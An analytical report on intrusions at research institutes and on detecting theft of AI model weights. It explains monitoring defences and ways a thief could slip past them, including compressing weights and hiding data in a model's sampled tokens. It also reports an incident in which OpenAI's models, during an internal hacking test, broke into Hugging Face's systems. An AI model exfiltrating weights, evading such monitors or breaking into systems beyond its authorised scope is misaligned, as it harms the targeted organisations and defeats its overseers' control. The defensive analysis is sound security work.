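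| NPCIL, India, 2019 | Probably a security company | Alert from CERT-In | Unknown | 8 weeks | Posts on Twitter | Unknown |
| US Energy Department, 2020 | FireEye | Public warning, perhaps a private one too | Up to about 8 months | 4 days | Politico | Unknown |
| KINAC, 2020–21 | KISTI's centre | Email | 6 months or more | 9 months | KINAC | Unknown |
| KAERI, 2021 | Disputed, probably KISTI's centre | Disputed, probably a message from the centre | 15–17 days | 18–20 days | A magazine, then a lawmaker | Officially no technology data, otherwise unknown |
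| JAXA, 2023 | Police, by most accounts | Outside warning | About 4 months, if entry was in June | 4–9 weeks | A newspaper | Personal and partners' data, amount unpublished |
| Korea National Diplomatic Academy, 2025–26 | Intelligence service | Alert to the foreign ministry | About 10 months | 5 months | A news report | Unknown, about 10,000 accounts at risk |
| Idaho National Laboratory, 2023 | The attackers announced it | Probably the attackers' post | Unknown, perhaps a day | Same day | The attackers | Records of 45,047 people |
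| Tianjin supercomputing centre, 2026 | Nobody known before the seller | Unknown | 6 months, by the seller's claim | Unknown | The seller | A few GB of samples, the rest unverified |
| JAXA, 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, public over 4 years after the attack | The government | Unknown |
| Meteorological Research Institute, Japan, 2022–23 | Unknown | Unknown | Up to a year | About 10 weeks | The institute and its parent agency | Possibly a year of emails |
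| National Time Service Center, China, 2022–24 | Unknown | Unknown | About 15 months (estimate) | About 15 months (estimate) | The government | Several kinds of data, amount unknown |
| US Energy Department, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 11 days at most | 5 days at most | An unnamed source | None reported |

A few of these victims are not research institutes, but they hold similar secrets and attract the same intruders. The table omits ISRO, because nobody has confirmed that an intruder got in, and Lawrence Berkeley, because its case is 25 years older than the next oldest. It also omits Jefferson Lab and Pacific Northwest, which were both attacked within months of Oak Ridge, because three rows for one department in one year would have given those attacks a lot of weight.

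### Who found the intruder and who told the public

Thirteen of the seventeen intrusions have a known or probable finder. Of these thirteen, the victims' own staff found three (23 per cent), outsiders found eight, and two came to light when someone published or offered the stolen data.

The 23 per cent figure depends heavily on which intrusions the table includes. Berkeley, Jefferson Lab and Pacific Northwest all caught intruders themselves, and adding them raises the share detected by victims to 6 of 16, or 38 per cent. JAXA also reported that it detected several intrusions in 2024. If "several" means three and each counts separately, the share rises to 9 of 19, or 47 per cent.

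The pattern of disclosure is different. Five victims told the public themselves, although Oak Ridge had little choice. Governments announced three of the breaches. Journalists, a lawmaker and people posting on Twitter revealed seven, and the attackers or a seller revealed the remaining two.

All three victims that found their own intruder also disclosed the breach themselves. Of the eight whose intruder an outsider found, only KINAC did. This difference may reflect which cases become public. When an institute finds an intruder itself, perhaps a dozen people know, and if they keep quiet, the case never reaches a table like this one. When an intelligence service or the police find the intruder, the ministry, the national emergency team and sometimes a parliamentary committee hear of it too, and any of them may talk to a reporter. Another possible explanation is that institutes with good monitoring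 are also more candid, and ANU fits that description.

### Dwell time, delay and loss

Fourteen rows allow at least a rough estimate of dwell time, and the median is about six months. Two of them, the Energy Department in 2020 and the Meteorological Research Institute, give only an upper limit. If the intruders in those two cases stayed only briefly, the median drops to about four and a half months.

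Except at KAERI, the attackers in the short intrusions drew attention to themselves. The Idaho attackers published the data, the Oak Ridge attackers sent more than 500 emails, and the SharePoint attackers broke into hundreds of organisations in two weeks. Outsiders were not noticeably faster at detecting intrusions than the victims' own staff. The three victims that found their own intruders took a week, five months and more than a year, while outsiders took from two weeks to more than fifteen months.

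The median disclosure delay is shorter, at about seven weeks, but it makes victims seem quicker to disclose than they were. Both Energy Department breaches became public within a week because somebody talked to a reporter. In such cases the delay measures how long the breach stayed secret, and nobody knows how long the victim would have waited. When victims or governments chose the timing themselves, the delay ranged from about a week at Oak Ridge to nine months at KINAC and perhaps fifteen months in China.

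The last column varies least. Only the NRC and Idaho have a count of files or people, and the NRC's count took more than seven years to become public. RUAG, ANU and Oak Ridge have a figure for the volume of data taken. No victim has published a list of what the intruders took. Early detection did not solve this at Oak Ridge, which noticed the intruder within a week but could not read the encrypted data the intruder had taken.

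### Mandiant's investigations in 2025

Mandiant publishes yearly figures on who first detects the intrusions it investigates. They make victims look considerably better at detection.

| | Victim found it | Outsider reported it | Attacker announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table above (13 cases with a known or probable finder) | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Mandiant, all investigations in 2025 | 52% | 34% | 14% |
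| Mandiant, ransomware cases only | 41% | 15% | 44% |

The sample consists of targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated between 1 January and 31 December 2025. Most of the victims were presumably paying customers, so they already knew of or suspected a problem and could afford help. They came from more than 16 industries. According to Kutscher, technology companies made up 17 per cent of the cases and financial firms 14.6 per cent, and business services and healthcare were the other large groups. Many such companies have security staff on duty day and night, which KINAC and KISTI's centre seem to have lacked.

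The attackers were different too. About 41 per cent of the groups that Mandiant tracked that year were after money and 16 per cent were spies. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims, which might explain some of the gap. At the extreme, if every announcement by an attacker came from a ransomware case, ransomware made up 14/44, or about 32 per cent, of the investigations. Victims then found 57 per cent of the remaining cases and outsiders found 43 per cent. With fewer ransomware cases, the outsiders' share of the rest would be between 34 and 43 per cent, still well short of 62 per cent. But the remaining cases include plenty of ordinary crime, so this share cannot be used as a detection rate for espionage.

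Even within Mandiant's own series, the shares change quickly. In 2024 victims and outsiders each detected 43 per cent of intrusions. A year later the victims' share had risen to 52 per cent, which Kutscher attributes to better monitoring inside organisations. That may be right, but the rise could also come partly from a different mix of cases, because the share of groups seeking money fell from 55 to 41 per cent and the share of spies doubled.

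Dwell time is easier to compare, because Mandiant reports espionage separately. The median was 14 days for all investigations and 122 days for espionage. That is not far from the six months in the table, given how rough those fourteen estimates are. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that attackers install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average, so the fifteen months at RUAG were long but not extraordinary.

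### Five years in Bulgaria's government networks

On 18 November 2026 Bulgaria's innovation ministry announced that hackers had been copying government documents since 2021. The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026) gives the total as more than 130 gigabytes, or 62 million pages, including cabinet papers and correspondence between ministries. The case does not belong in the table of institutes because it affected most of a government, but it lasted longer than any intrusion listed in that table.

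A new national monitoring system found the hackers. In its statement, *Държавата прекъсна най-продължителната известна кибершпионска операция срещу българската администрация* ("State cuts off the longest known cyber-espionage operation against the Bulgarian administration"), the ministry says that earlier defences had not worked as one integrated system. It believes the activity would probably have stayed hidden indefinitely without the new system. Although the ministry has every reason to praise a system it has just introduced, the sequence of events supports its view, since the older tools had missed the hackers for years and the new one caught them while it was still being installed.

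The public learned of the breach well before November. Mediapool's *Държавата откри, че административни мрежи са хаквани с години* (2026) ("State discovers that administrative networks have been hacked for years") carried a short announcement on 5 August, as did Frognews. If the Straits Times is right that the first suspicious activity was in August, the government disclosed the breach within four days. It gave the scale three and a half months later, which is quick compared with the NRC.

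Some of the details are doubtful. The figure of 62 million pages was probably calculated from the 130 gigabytes rather than counted from real documents, because it works out to about 2,100 bytes per page, roughly the size of a page of plain text and far smaller than a scan. Spread over five years, the copying comes to only about 70 megabytes a day from an entire government.

The start date is also imprecise. Duma's *Хакери източили за 5 години над 62 милиона страници държавни документи* (2026) ("Hackers drained over 62 million pages of state documents in five years") quotes the minister, Ivan Vassilev, as dating the intrusion to "2021–2022". Vassilev would not name the countries the hackers operated from, and said investigators had not established whether they worked for a state. The government asked prosecutors to examine whether state institutions had failed during the years when nobody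 noticed the intrusion. No other government or institute in the table is known to have done the same.

### Why the table is not a base rate

The table does not show what share of all intrusions institutes detect on their own. It includes only intrusions that became public, and the chance that an intrusion becomes public probably depends on who detected it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, of which institutes find 50, outsiders find 30, and nobody finds 20. Institutes keep most of their own discoveries quiet, so only 5 of their 50 become public. Of the 30 found by outsiders, 15 become public, because more people know about them.

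| | Number | Become public |
|---|---|---|
| Found by institutes | 50 | 5 |
| Found by outsiders | 30 | 15 |
| Never found | 20 | 0 |

Institutes found 50 of the 80 detected cases, or 62.5 per cent, but only 5 of the 20 that newspaper readers would know of. Those readers would conclude that institutes detect a quarter of intrusions and need outsiders to find the rest.

The distortion depends on how much more likely a breach is to become public when an outsider finds it. In the example, it is five times as likely (50 per cent against 10), so the institutes' discoveries count for only a fifth as much as they should relative to outsiders'. In the real cases, leaving aside Idaho and Tianjin, victims found three breaches and outsiders found eight. If both kinds of discovery were equally likely to become public, victims found about 27 per cent of the total. If outsiders' discoveries were five times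 as likely to become public, the true ratio of victims' discoveries to outsiders' was 15 to 8, and victims found about 65 per cent. Victims found half if outsiders' discoveries were about 2.7 times as likely to become public.

The pattern of disclosures suggests that intrusions found by outsiders are more likely to become public than those an institute finds itself, though nobody knows how much more likely. Outsiders' discoveries often leaked. Governments also sometimes publicise a breach to accuse another state, and their own agencies tend to have found those breaches. Privacy laws reduce the difference, because an institute that loses personal data may have to tell the people affected, whoever found the intruder. ANU, for example, had to warn its staff and students.

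### Intrusions that nobody finds

Undetected breaches cause the opposite error. In the example, institutes found 62.5 per cent of the detected intrusions but only 50 per cent of all intrusions. Institutes and outsiders together found 80 per cent of all intrusions, but the figure will be 100 per cent in any list of known breaches, because such a list includes only breaches that somebody has found.

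The example's figure of 20 undetected intrusions is arbitrary. If it were 300, institutes would have found 50 of 380 intrusions, or 13 per cent, but the public record would still consist of the same 20 breaches. Even careful study of the published cases therefore cannot show whether 20 or 300 intrusions went undetected.

Mandiant's 52 per cent has the same weakness, since nobody hires investigators for an intrusion that nobody has noticed. The dwell times have it too. An intruder who got in three years ago and is still there undetected isn't counted in the median, and the spies who are hardest to detect are the most likely to be left out. The Bulgarian breach was missing in this way until August 2026, so a survey of detection times in Bulgaria's ministries a year earlier would have omitted their worst case and produced a reassuring number.

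The two errors may not cancel out. Uneven publicity makes institutes look worse than outsiders at detecting intrusions, while undetected breaches make both look better than they are. The rate of self-detection in press reports could therefore be low whether institutes catch most of their intruders or hardly any.

### Poor detection or a working national system

Some individual cases are more informative than the totals because they show what evidence the victim had. Several institutes had signs of the intruder and did not follow them up. KINAC had its firewall log, China's time centre had records of the disabled antivirus software, and ANU had the hostile server that its staff closed in December. All three could have noticed that something was wrong without an intelligence agency's secret sources. These cases are the best evidence for the view that institutes are poor at detection, and the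 long dwell times also fit that view.

The same record can also look like a national system working as intended. A small institute cannot employ analysts around the clock, and a state may sensibly give that work to a central body that sees many networks at once. Bodies belonging to the victim's own state found five of the eight intrusions that outsiders detected: Canada's signals agency, KISTI's centre (twice), the Japanese police and South Korea's intelligence service. If the state as a whole counts as the defender, it found 8 of the 13 intrusions, including the three that victims found themselves. Counting Bulgaria's monitoring system would bring the total to nine. Some victims, such as the Energy Department with the SolarWinds back door, also had little chance of detecting the intrusion themselves.

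But the other three warnings, to RUAG, NPCIL and the Energy Department, apparently did not start with the victim's own state. National systems also have to be fast and pass warnings on. Bulgaria had no system that could do this for about five years.

The two views are compatible, since an institute can be bad at finding intruders even if its country's central agencies are good at it. An outside warning is weak evidence against an institute unless its own records already contained something a competent person would have followed up. For most victims, this is not publicly known. Where it is, as at KINAC, it usually reflects badly on the institute. The national agencies deserve credit for finding intruders that their institutes had missed, but not much for speed. The dwell time is public for four of the five cases they found, and it was shorter than about four months only at KAERI, where the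 warning was still apparently delayed until Monday.

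## What evidence a theft of model weights would leave

Nobody has reported that any of these intruders stole an AI model. A thief who wanted one would take its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Weights take up far more space than the documents spies usually steal, and a laboratory keeps them in relatively few files, so a theft ought to be easier to notice. How much easier depends on how slowly the thief is willing to copy the files and whether the laboratory knows where all its copies are.

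### Where the copies are and what reads them

In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices, which are large tables of numbers. They are usually stored on disk as a set of big files. Their total size is the number of parameters (the individual numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 2 terabytes at two bytes.

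Most copies are in data centres, but Thiergart said that some were still on researchers' laptops. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), warned that an organisation may also have untracked copies on its internal network, because researchers copy the weights to another server to work on them. Backups create more copies, as does training software, which saves the unfinished model at intervals in case of a crash.

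Programs read weights far more often than people do. A server that answers users' questions loads all the weights into memory when it starts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force, lists training, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and interpretability research (which examines a model's internal workings) as the other work that needs direct access. Everyone else can send the model questions without opening the files. A laboratory can therefore list the machines and accounts that should read the weights, which it could not realistically do for its ordinary documents.

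### A terabyte, quickly or slowly

Sending one terabyte over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second takes about 2.2 hours. A terabyte is roughly 43 times as much data as investigators measured leaving RUAG in more than a year, and a transfer that fast could stand out even at a busy institute.

A thief who spread the same terabyte over 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage cases, would average only 0.76 megabits a second, or 8.2 gigabytes a day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that companies running models for customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. The theft would add less than 3 per cent to daily traffic of 300 gigabytes.

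A theft may be even harder to notice at a research computing centre, because its partners download simulation results and measurements in bulk. If a centre sends out 10 terabytes on an average day, the thief's share would be less than 0.1 per cent, and one physicist fetching a data set could change the daily total by much more. The centre would be unlikely to notice the extra volume, though it might still notice data going to an unfamiliar destination.

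The thief may not need the full terabyte either. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression must keep a model quick to run, whereas a thief can accept a slow repair afterwards. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens (words or parts of words), around 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

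If a trillion-parameter model survived the same treatment, it would shrink to about 144 gigabytes.

| Time taken | Full terabyte, average speed | Compressed to 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour night | 278 megabits a second | 40 megabits a second |
| 122 days | 0.76 megabits a second (8.2 GB a day) | 0.11 megabits a second (1.2 GB a day) |
| 393 days | 0.24 megabits a second (2.5 GB a day) | 0.03 megabits a second (0.4 GB a day) |

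The figures for compressed file sizes are speculative. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to about 1.5 bits each, its score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although they retrained it on far less text. They suggest that very large models may compress even better, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and they did not fully test what the largest of those models could still do. A laboratory should probably assume that a thief can shrink the files several times over, but not rely on any exact figure.

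The slower the theft, the less the stolen model is worth, because models become outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who takes 393 days gets a model that others could train with about a third of the original computing power. The model may still be well worth having, especially for a state that could not have trained it at all.

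### Records of who opened the files

RAND's 2024 study sorted defences into five security levels by the attackers they could probably stop. Later work builds on these levels, though they were never a formal standard. They also show which detection measures specialists considered basic and which advanced.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of monitoring and containment at that level |
|---|---|---|
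| 1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Records that nobody can edit, and control of stray copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated alarms for unusual activity, and decoys |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected in hardware, and hardware limits on output |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

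RAND thought in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. In May 2025 one specialist, Thiergart, guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. If so, a typical company had tamper-resistant access records but might not have had decoys or automated alarms. Companies have had eighteen months to improve since then, but many of the institutes in the earlier cases faced state hackers, and defending against them requires at least level 4.

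An access log is most useful when the thief does something new, such as reading the weights from an administrator's account that has never read them before. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) its rule that two people must authorise access to weights. Under such a rule, any read in the log without a matching approval is suspicious.

An access log is much less useful if the intruder takes over a machine that reads the weights every day. Another read from that machine would look normal, and the intruder may not need one because the weights are already in the machine's memory. A copy of the weights on a laptop or a forgotten server may have no access log at all. Even a good log on the server that stores the weights would miss the kind of disk cloning that Mandiant describes.

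### Decoy files

A laboratory can also plant a decoy, or honeypot, which is a set of files that looks like a valuable model but has no use. No employee has a reason to open it, so an alarm on it should seldom go off by mistake. Pacific Northwest's rule about powerful accounts had the same advantage in 2011. The laboratory would have to exclude its own backup and indexing programs from the alarm because they read everything, so an intruder who controlled one of those programs could open the decoy unnoticed.

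Decoy files work best against someone who is exploring the system. An insider knows which files are real, and so does an intruder who has watched which ones load onto the servers that answer queries. An unopened decoy is therefore weak evidence that nobody has taken the model.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of model weights helps defenders most when the defenders limit how much data can leave the network. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had limited outbound traffic from the secure systems that hold its weights, and that its security systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use. It called these controls preliminary, but expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It said the work had also had the benefit of forcing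 it to learn how data flowed out of its own network.

RAND's experts had disagreed sharply about such limits a year earlier. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different organisations in mind, since a company that sends images and video to millions of customers needs more bandwidth than a laboratory whose model produces text for its own staff.

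Such a laboratory would have to limit outgoing data to about 39 megabytes a day for the compressed 144 gigabytes to take ten years to leave. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text-only service receives ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day, which is about 30 kilobytes. The limit would allow about 1,300 such users, and more if the laboratory compressed the text before sending it.

However, the limit has to apply to the systems that hold the weights, not the whole institute, because a centre that sends its partners 10 terabytes a day can't restrict itself to 39 megabytes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the few systems that need direct access to the weights, with hardware that caps the flow of data out of them. This relies on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. Bigger transfers, such as moving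 a model to another site, would have to travel on encrypted physical media under guard. Network limits can't stop someone from smuggling out a disk, so the draft also has strict rules about who may enter and requires two people to be present.

Such a cap works even if nobody notices the theft, as Thiergart and colleagues emphasise, but it does little for detection. A laboratory could stop a thief for years without learning that there was one, unless it also compared its traffic with what its users should be generating. The draft recommends this kind of monitoring, including a running account of bandwidth and profiles of normal traffic. An extra gigabyte a day would be obvious inside an enclave, where the normal flow is small and regular, but not at the edge of a large research network.

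### Checking the model's answers

An intruder who controls a server that answers users' prompts may try to smuggle the weights out inside the answers. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a program picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The intruder can hide data in ordinary-looking text by changing which tokens the program picks.

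To detect theft of model weights, Rinberg and colleagues propose that the laboratory log every question, answer and seed, and that a separate, trusted server recalculate a random sample of the answers. Using the same model, question and seed, the server should get the same tokens.

In practice the match is imperfect, because processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In these experiments, rounding left more than one plausible choice for about 2 per cent of tokens. The checker therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to pick each token, given the seed and normal rounding, and flags the improbable ones. To avoid being flagged, a thief can use only tokens that the checker would accept. If the checker would accept *n* tokens at some point in the text, that point can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of hidden data, which is none for one token and one bit for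 two. Adding up these limits across the text gives the maximum amount of data that can leak without a flag, whatever method the thief uses to hide it.

The researchers tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the checker limited hidden data to under 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. This would slow a thief by a factor of at least 200, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. However, some spies stay in a network for longer than that, and compressing the model would shorten the theft.

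The low false-positive rate can also mislead, because it applies to each token. At 0.01 per cent, 250 honest answers of 200 tokens each produce about five false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the earlier classifier with a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the classifier rated dangerous. The rule raised an alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest runs of 250 answers and missed one kind of attack completely. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine flags on individual tokens, so the result counts against that rule more than against replaying answers in general.

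Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer they multiply it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Take q = 0.05 and λ = 5 as an example. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.75 and a clean one by 0.75. If 5 per cent of answers are suspicious, as expected from an honest server, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If an attack raises the share to 30 per cent, the score typically passes 200 after about 16 answers. The researchers set their alarm at 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, to 1 per cent. The guarantee holds only while the questions and the equipment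 stay similar to those used to estimate q.

In tests, the score raised no false alarms and caught every simulated attack by an intruder who did not know the random numbers, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who did know them could imitate the rounding errors in honest answers. Against such an intruder, the monitor reliably caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model with 32 billion parameters, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from another of about the same size, whose honest answers contained more errors that could mask a leak.

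At a small laboratory, even the missed leak would be too slow to steal the model. The 1,300 users in the earlier calculation would receive about 8.7 million tokens a day, and at 0.030 bits per token the compressed model would take about 12,000 years to leak. At a commercial service that produced a trillion tokens a day, it would take a little over five weeks. Short secrets such as passwords could leak from either, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge.

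This check works only if the logs are trustworthy, the checking server is free of intruders, and the model's answers are the only way to get the weights out. Many of the hacked institutes did not meet these conditions. The last is the hardest to meet. A thief who copies the files over an ordinary network connection never alters an answer, so the checker would find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues say that their system is not enough on its own.

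### A mark inside the weights

The other instruments are meant to detect a theft while it is happening. A forensic watermark could help afterwards, if someone finds a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested one that encodes a 128-bit message through tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. The message gives the time and the place, such as a particular data centre or server. An error-correcting code lets the laboratory read the message even if some bits have changed.

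Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on a single processor, once the weights and data were loaded. A laboratory could therefore give each server's copy its own mark and change the marks regularly. If a copy turned up two years later, its mark would show roughly when and where the thief took it, even if every log from that time was gone. None of the institutes discussed so far had a comparable way to trace its documents.

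The researchers then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3 per cent of the message's bits changed, and the researchers recovered the whole message without error. They did not test whether someone could remove the mark deliberately. The fine-tuning was also mild compared with the billion tokens they used to repair a compressed model, and heavy compression changes the weights much more than fine-tuning does. The watermark takes little enough effort to be worth adding, but a determined state might well remove it.

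The other two defences were less successful. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Rearranging the weights at intervals was meant to stop pieces stolen at different times from fitting together. It failed in principle because an attacker can calculate a standard arrangement and convert the pieces to it, though rebuilding a whole model this way proved much harder than rebuilding one layer.

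### When the logs run out

Intrusions that Mandiant investigated involving the BRICKSTORM back door lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. A laboratory with 90 days of logs that found an intruder after 393 days would have no logs from the first 303. If the intruder had copied the weights in one night during that period, the remaining logs would contain no record of the theft.

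A slow, even transfer could be more misleading. The surviving logs would show only about 230 gigabytes of the terabyte leaving. Because part of a model is far less useful than the whole, the laboratory might conclude that the thief had been interrupted and had only a useless fragment, when the thief had copied the entire model.

Keeping logs long enough is easier for weights than for most data. Suppose machines and staff open the weights 1,000 times a day and each access adds a one-kilobyte log entry. Ten years of entries would fit into less than 4 gigabytes. Complete recordings of network traffic are far larger, but daily totals for each destination are also small. A laboratory that deletes its general logs after 90 days has no good reason to delete the access logs and daily totals too.

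Keeping old logs doesn't help if the intruder stopped a machine from recording them in the first place. Mandiant recommends an alert whenever a log ends unexpectedly, and regular checks that important systems still produce the expected logs. These checks are especially important for servers that hold the weights in memory, because an intruder there may be able to copy the weights without opening the files.

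### If the copy never surfaces

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. These leaks became known because copies circulated online. They therefore provide little evidence about thieves who keep what they take to themselves, just as Idaho's published personnel files provide little about quieter intruders.

A thief who sold access to a stolen model would run some risk of detection. Rinberg and colleagues describe existing tests that compare a public service's answers with those of a reference model, and a laboratory could use one to check whether a rival's service was running the stolen weights. The result would be less certain if the model had been fine-tuned. If an intelligence service ran the model in its own data centre, the laboratory would have no service to test and no copy to check for a watermark. It would then have only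 its own records as evidence, unless someone on the thief's side revealed the theft.

Those records could be better than any that RUAG or JAXA had. A laboratory that had confined its weights to an enclave, capped the traffic and kept years of access logs could say with some confidence that nobody had taken a terabyte of data out through the network. If it had let copies spread across servers and laptops, the size of the files would do little to reveal a theft unless the thief moved them quickly.

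Even a well-prepared laboratory could lose much of the value of its work without losing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the methods behind a model also exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, and can leak through channels that carry very little data. Thiergart said such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Limiting bandwidth would not stop a thief from taking those lines, and the theft would leave the weights untouched.

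## Whether a national AI laboratory would be told, and whether it would tell

No national AI laboratory has announced a theft of its model weights, so the nearest evidence of how one might behave comes from companies. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from employees' discussions of its latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the theft in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which The Star also published as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

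### What AI developers noticed and disclosed

OpenAI's executives told their staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, at least fourteen months before it became public. According to two people familiar with the matter, they kept it private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed that the hacker was acting privately and knew of no link to another state, and the company did not tell the FBI or any other police force. The public does not know how OpenAI discovered the intrusion or what evidence the executives had for their belief. A company can rarely determine alone whether a hacker has ties to a foreign government, and the FBI might have recognised this one from other cases.

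Google caught an engineer, Linwei Ding, but at first missed most of what he had taken. The indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), describes how he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He first copied their contents into a notes program, which helped him avoid immediate detection. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files. Google found the earlier files three weeks later, when it searched his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

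The search worked because Google's records went back at least nineteen months. Ninety days of logs would have gone back only to the end of September 2023 and missed the whole first year of uploads. The FBI then searched Ding's accounts and found the files, so prosecutors could describe what had been taken in far more detail than RUAG or JAXA could. Even so, their count grew from more than 500 files to more than 1,000 in a later indictment, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

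The public heard of the theft in March 2024, when prosecutors charged Ding. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets concerned the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, not the weights of any model. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

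Model weights have leaked from Meta and Mistral, and both leaks came to light when copies appeared online. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within weeks anyone could download it. Two US senators then asked the company how it had assessed that risk, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, published by Senator Hawley's office. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on the forum 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that users tested it and speculated that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer. He described the copy as compressed and watermarked, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, and the watermark may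 have helped Mistral trace it. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so their own access logs could hardly have shown the leak.

Outsiders also broke the news of two incidents in 2026. In April Bloomberg reported that members of a private chat group had been using Anthropic's Mythos model since the day it was announced, although the company had restricted it to about 40 organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group reportedly used the model through a contractor's access, and there is no sign that it copied the weights, although the headline says "leaked". In May hackers offered about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's internal code for sale. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected (TechRadar, *Hackers threaten to leak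 Mistral files online*).

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, detected an intrusion itself and announced it the same week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability.

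In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This sentence directly followed a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so many readers would have thought that OpenAI itself had detected that attack. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a narrower account. The dates below come from the two companies' publications, except the first, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

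| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its models, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its models on its own network |
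| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the models' files and makes the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI noticed independently that its models were misbehaving on its own network, but only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. It did not detect the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI would probably have found the connection without the announcement, because the credentials pointed to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by then.

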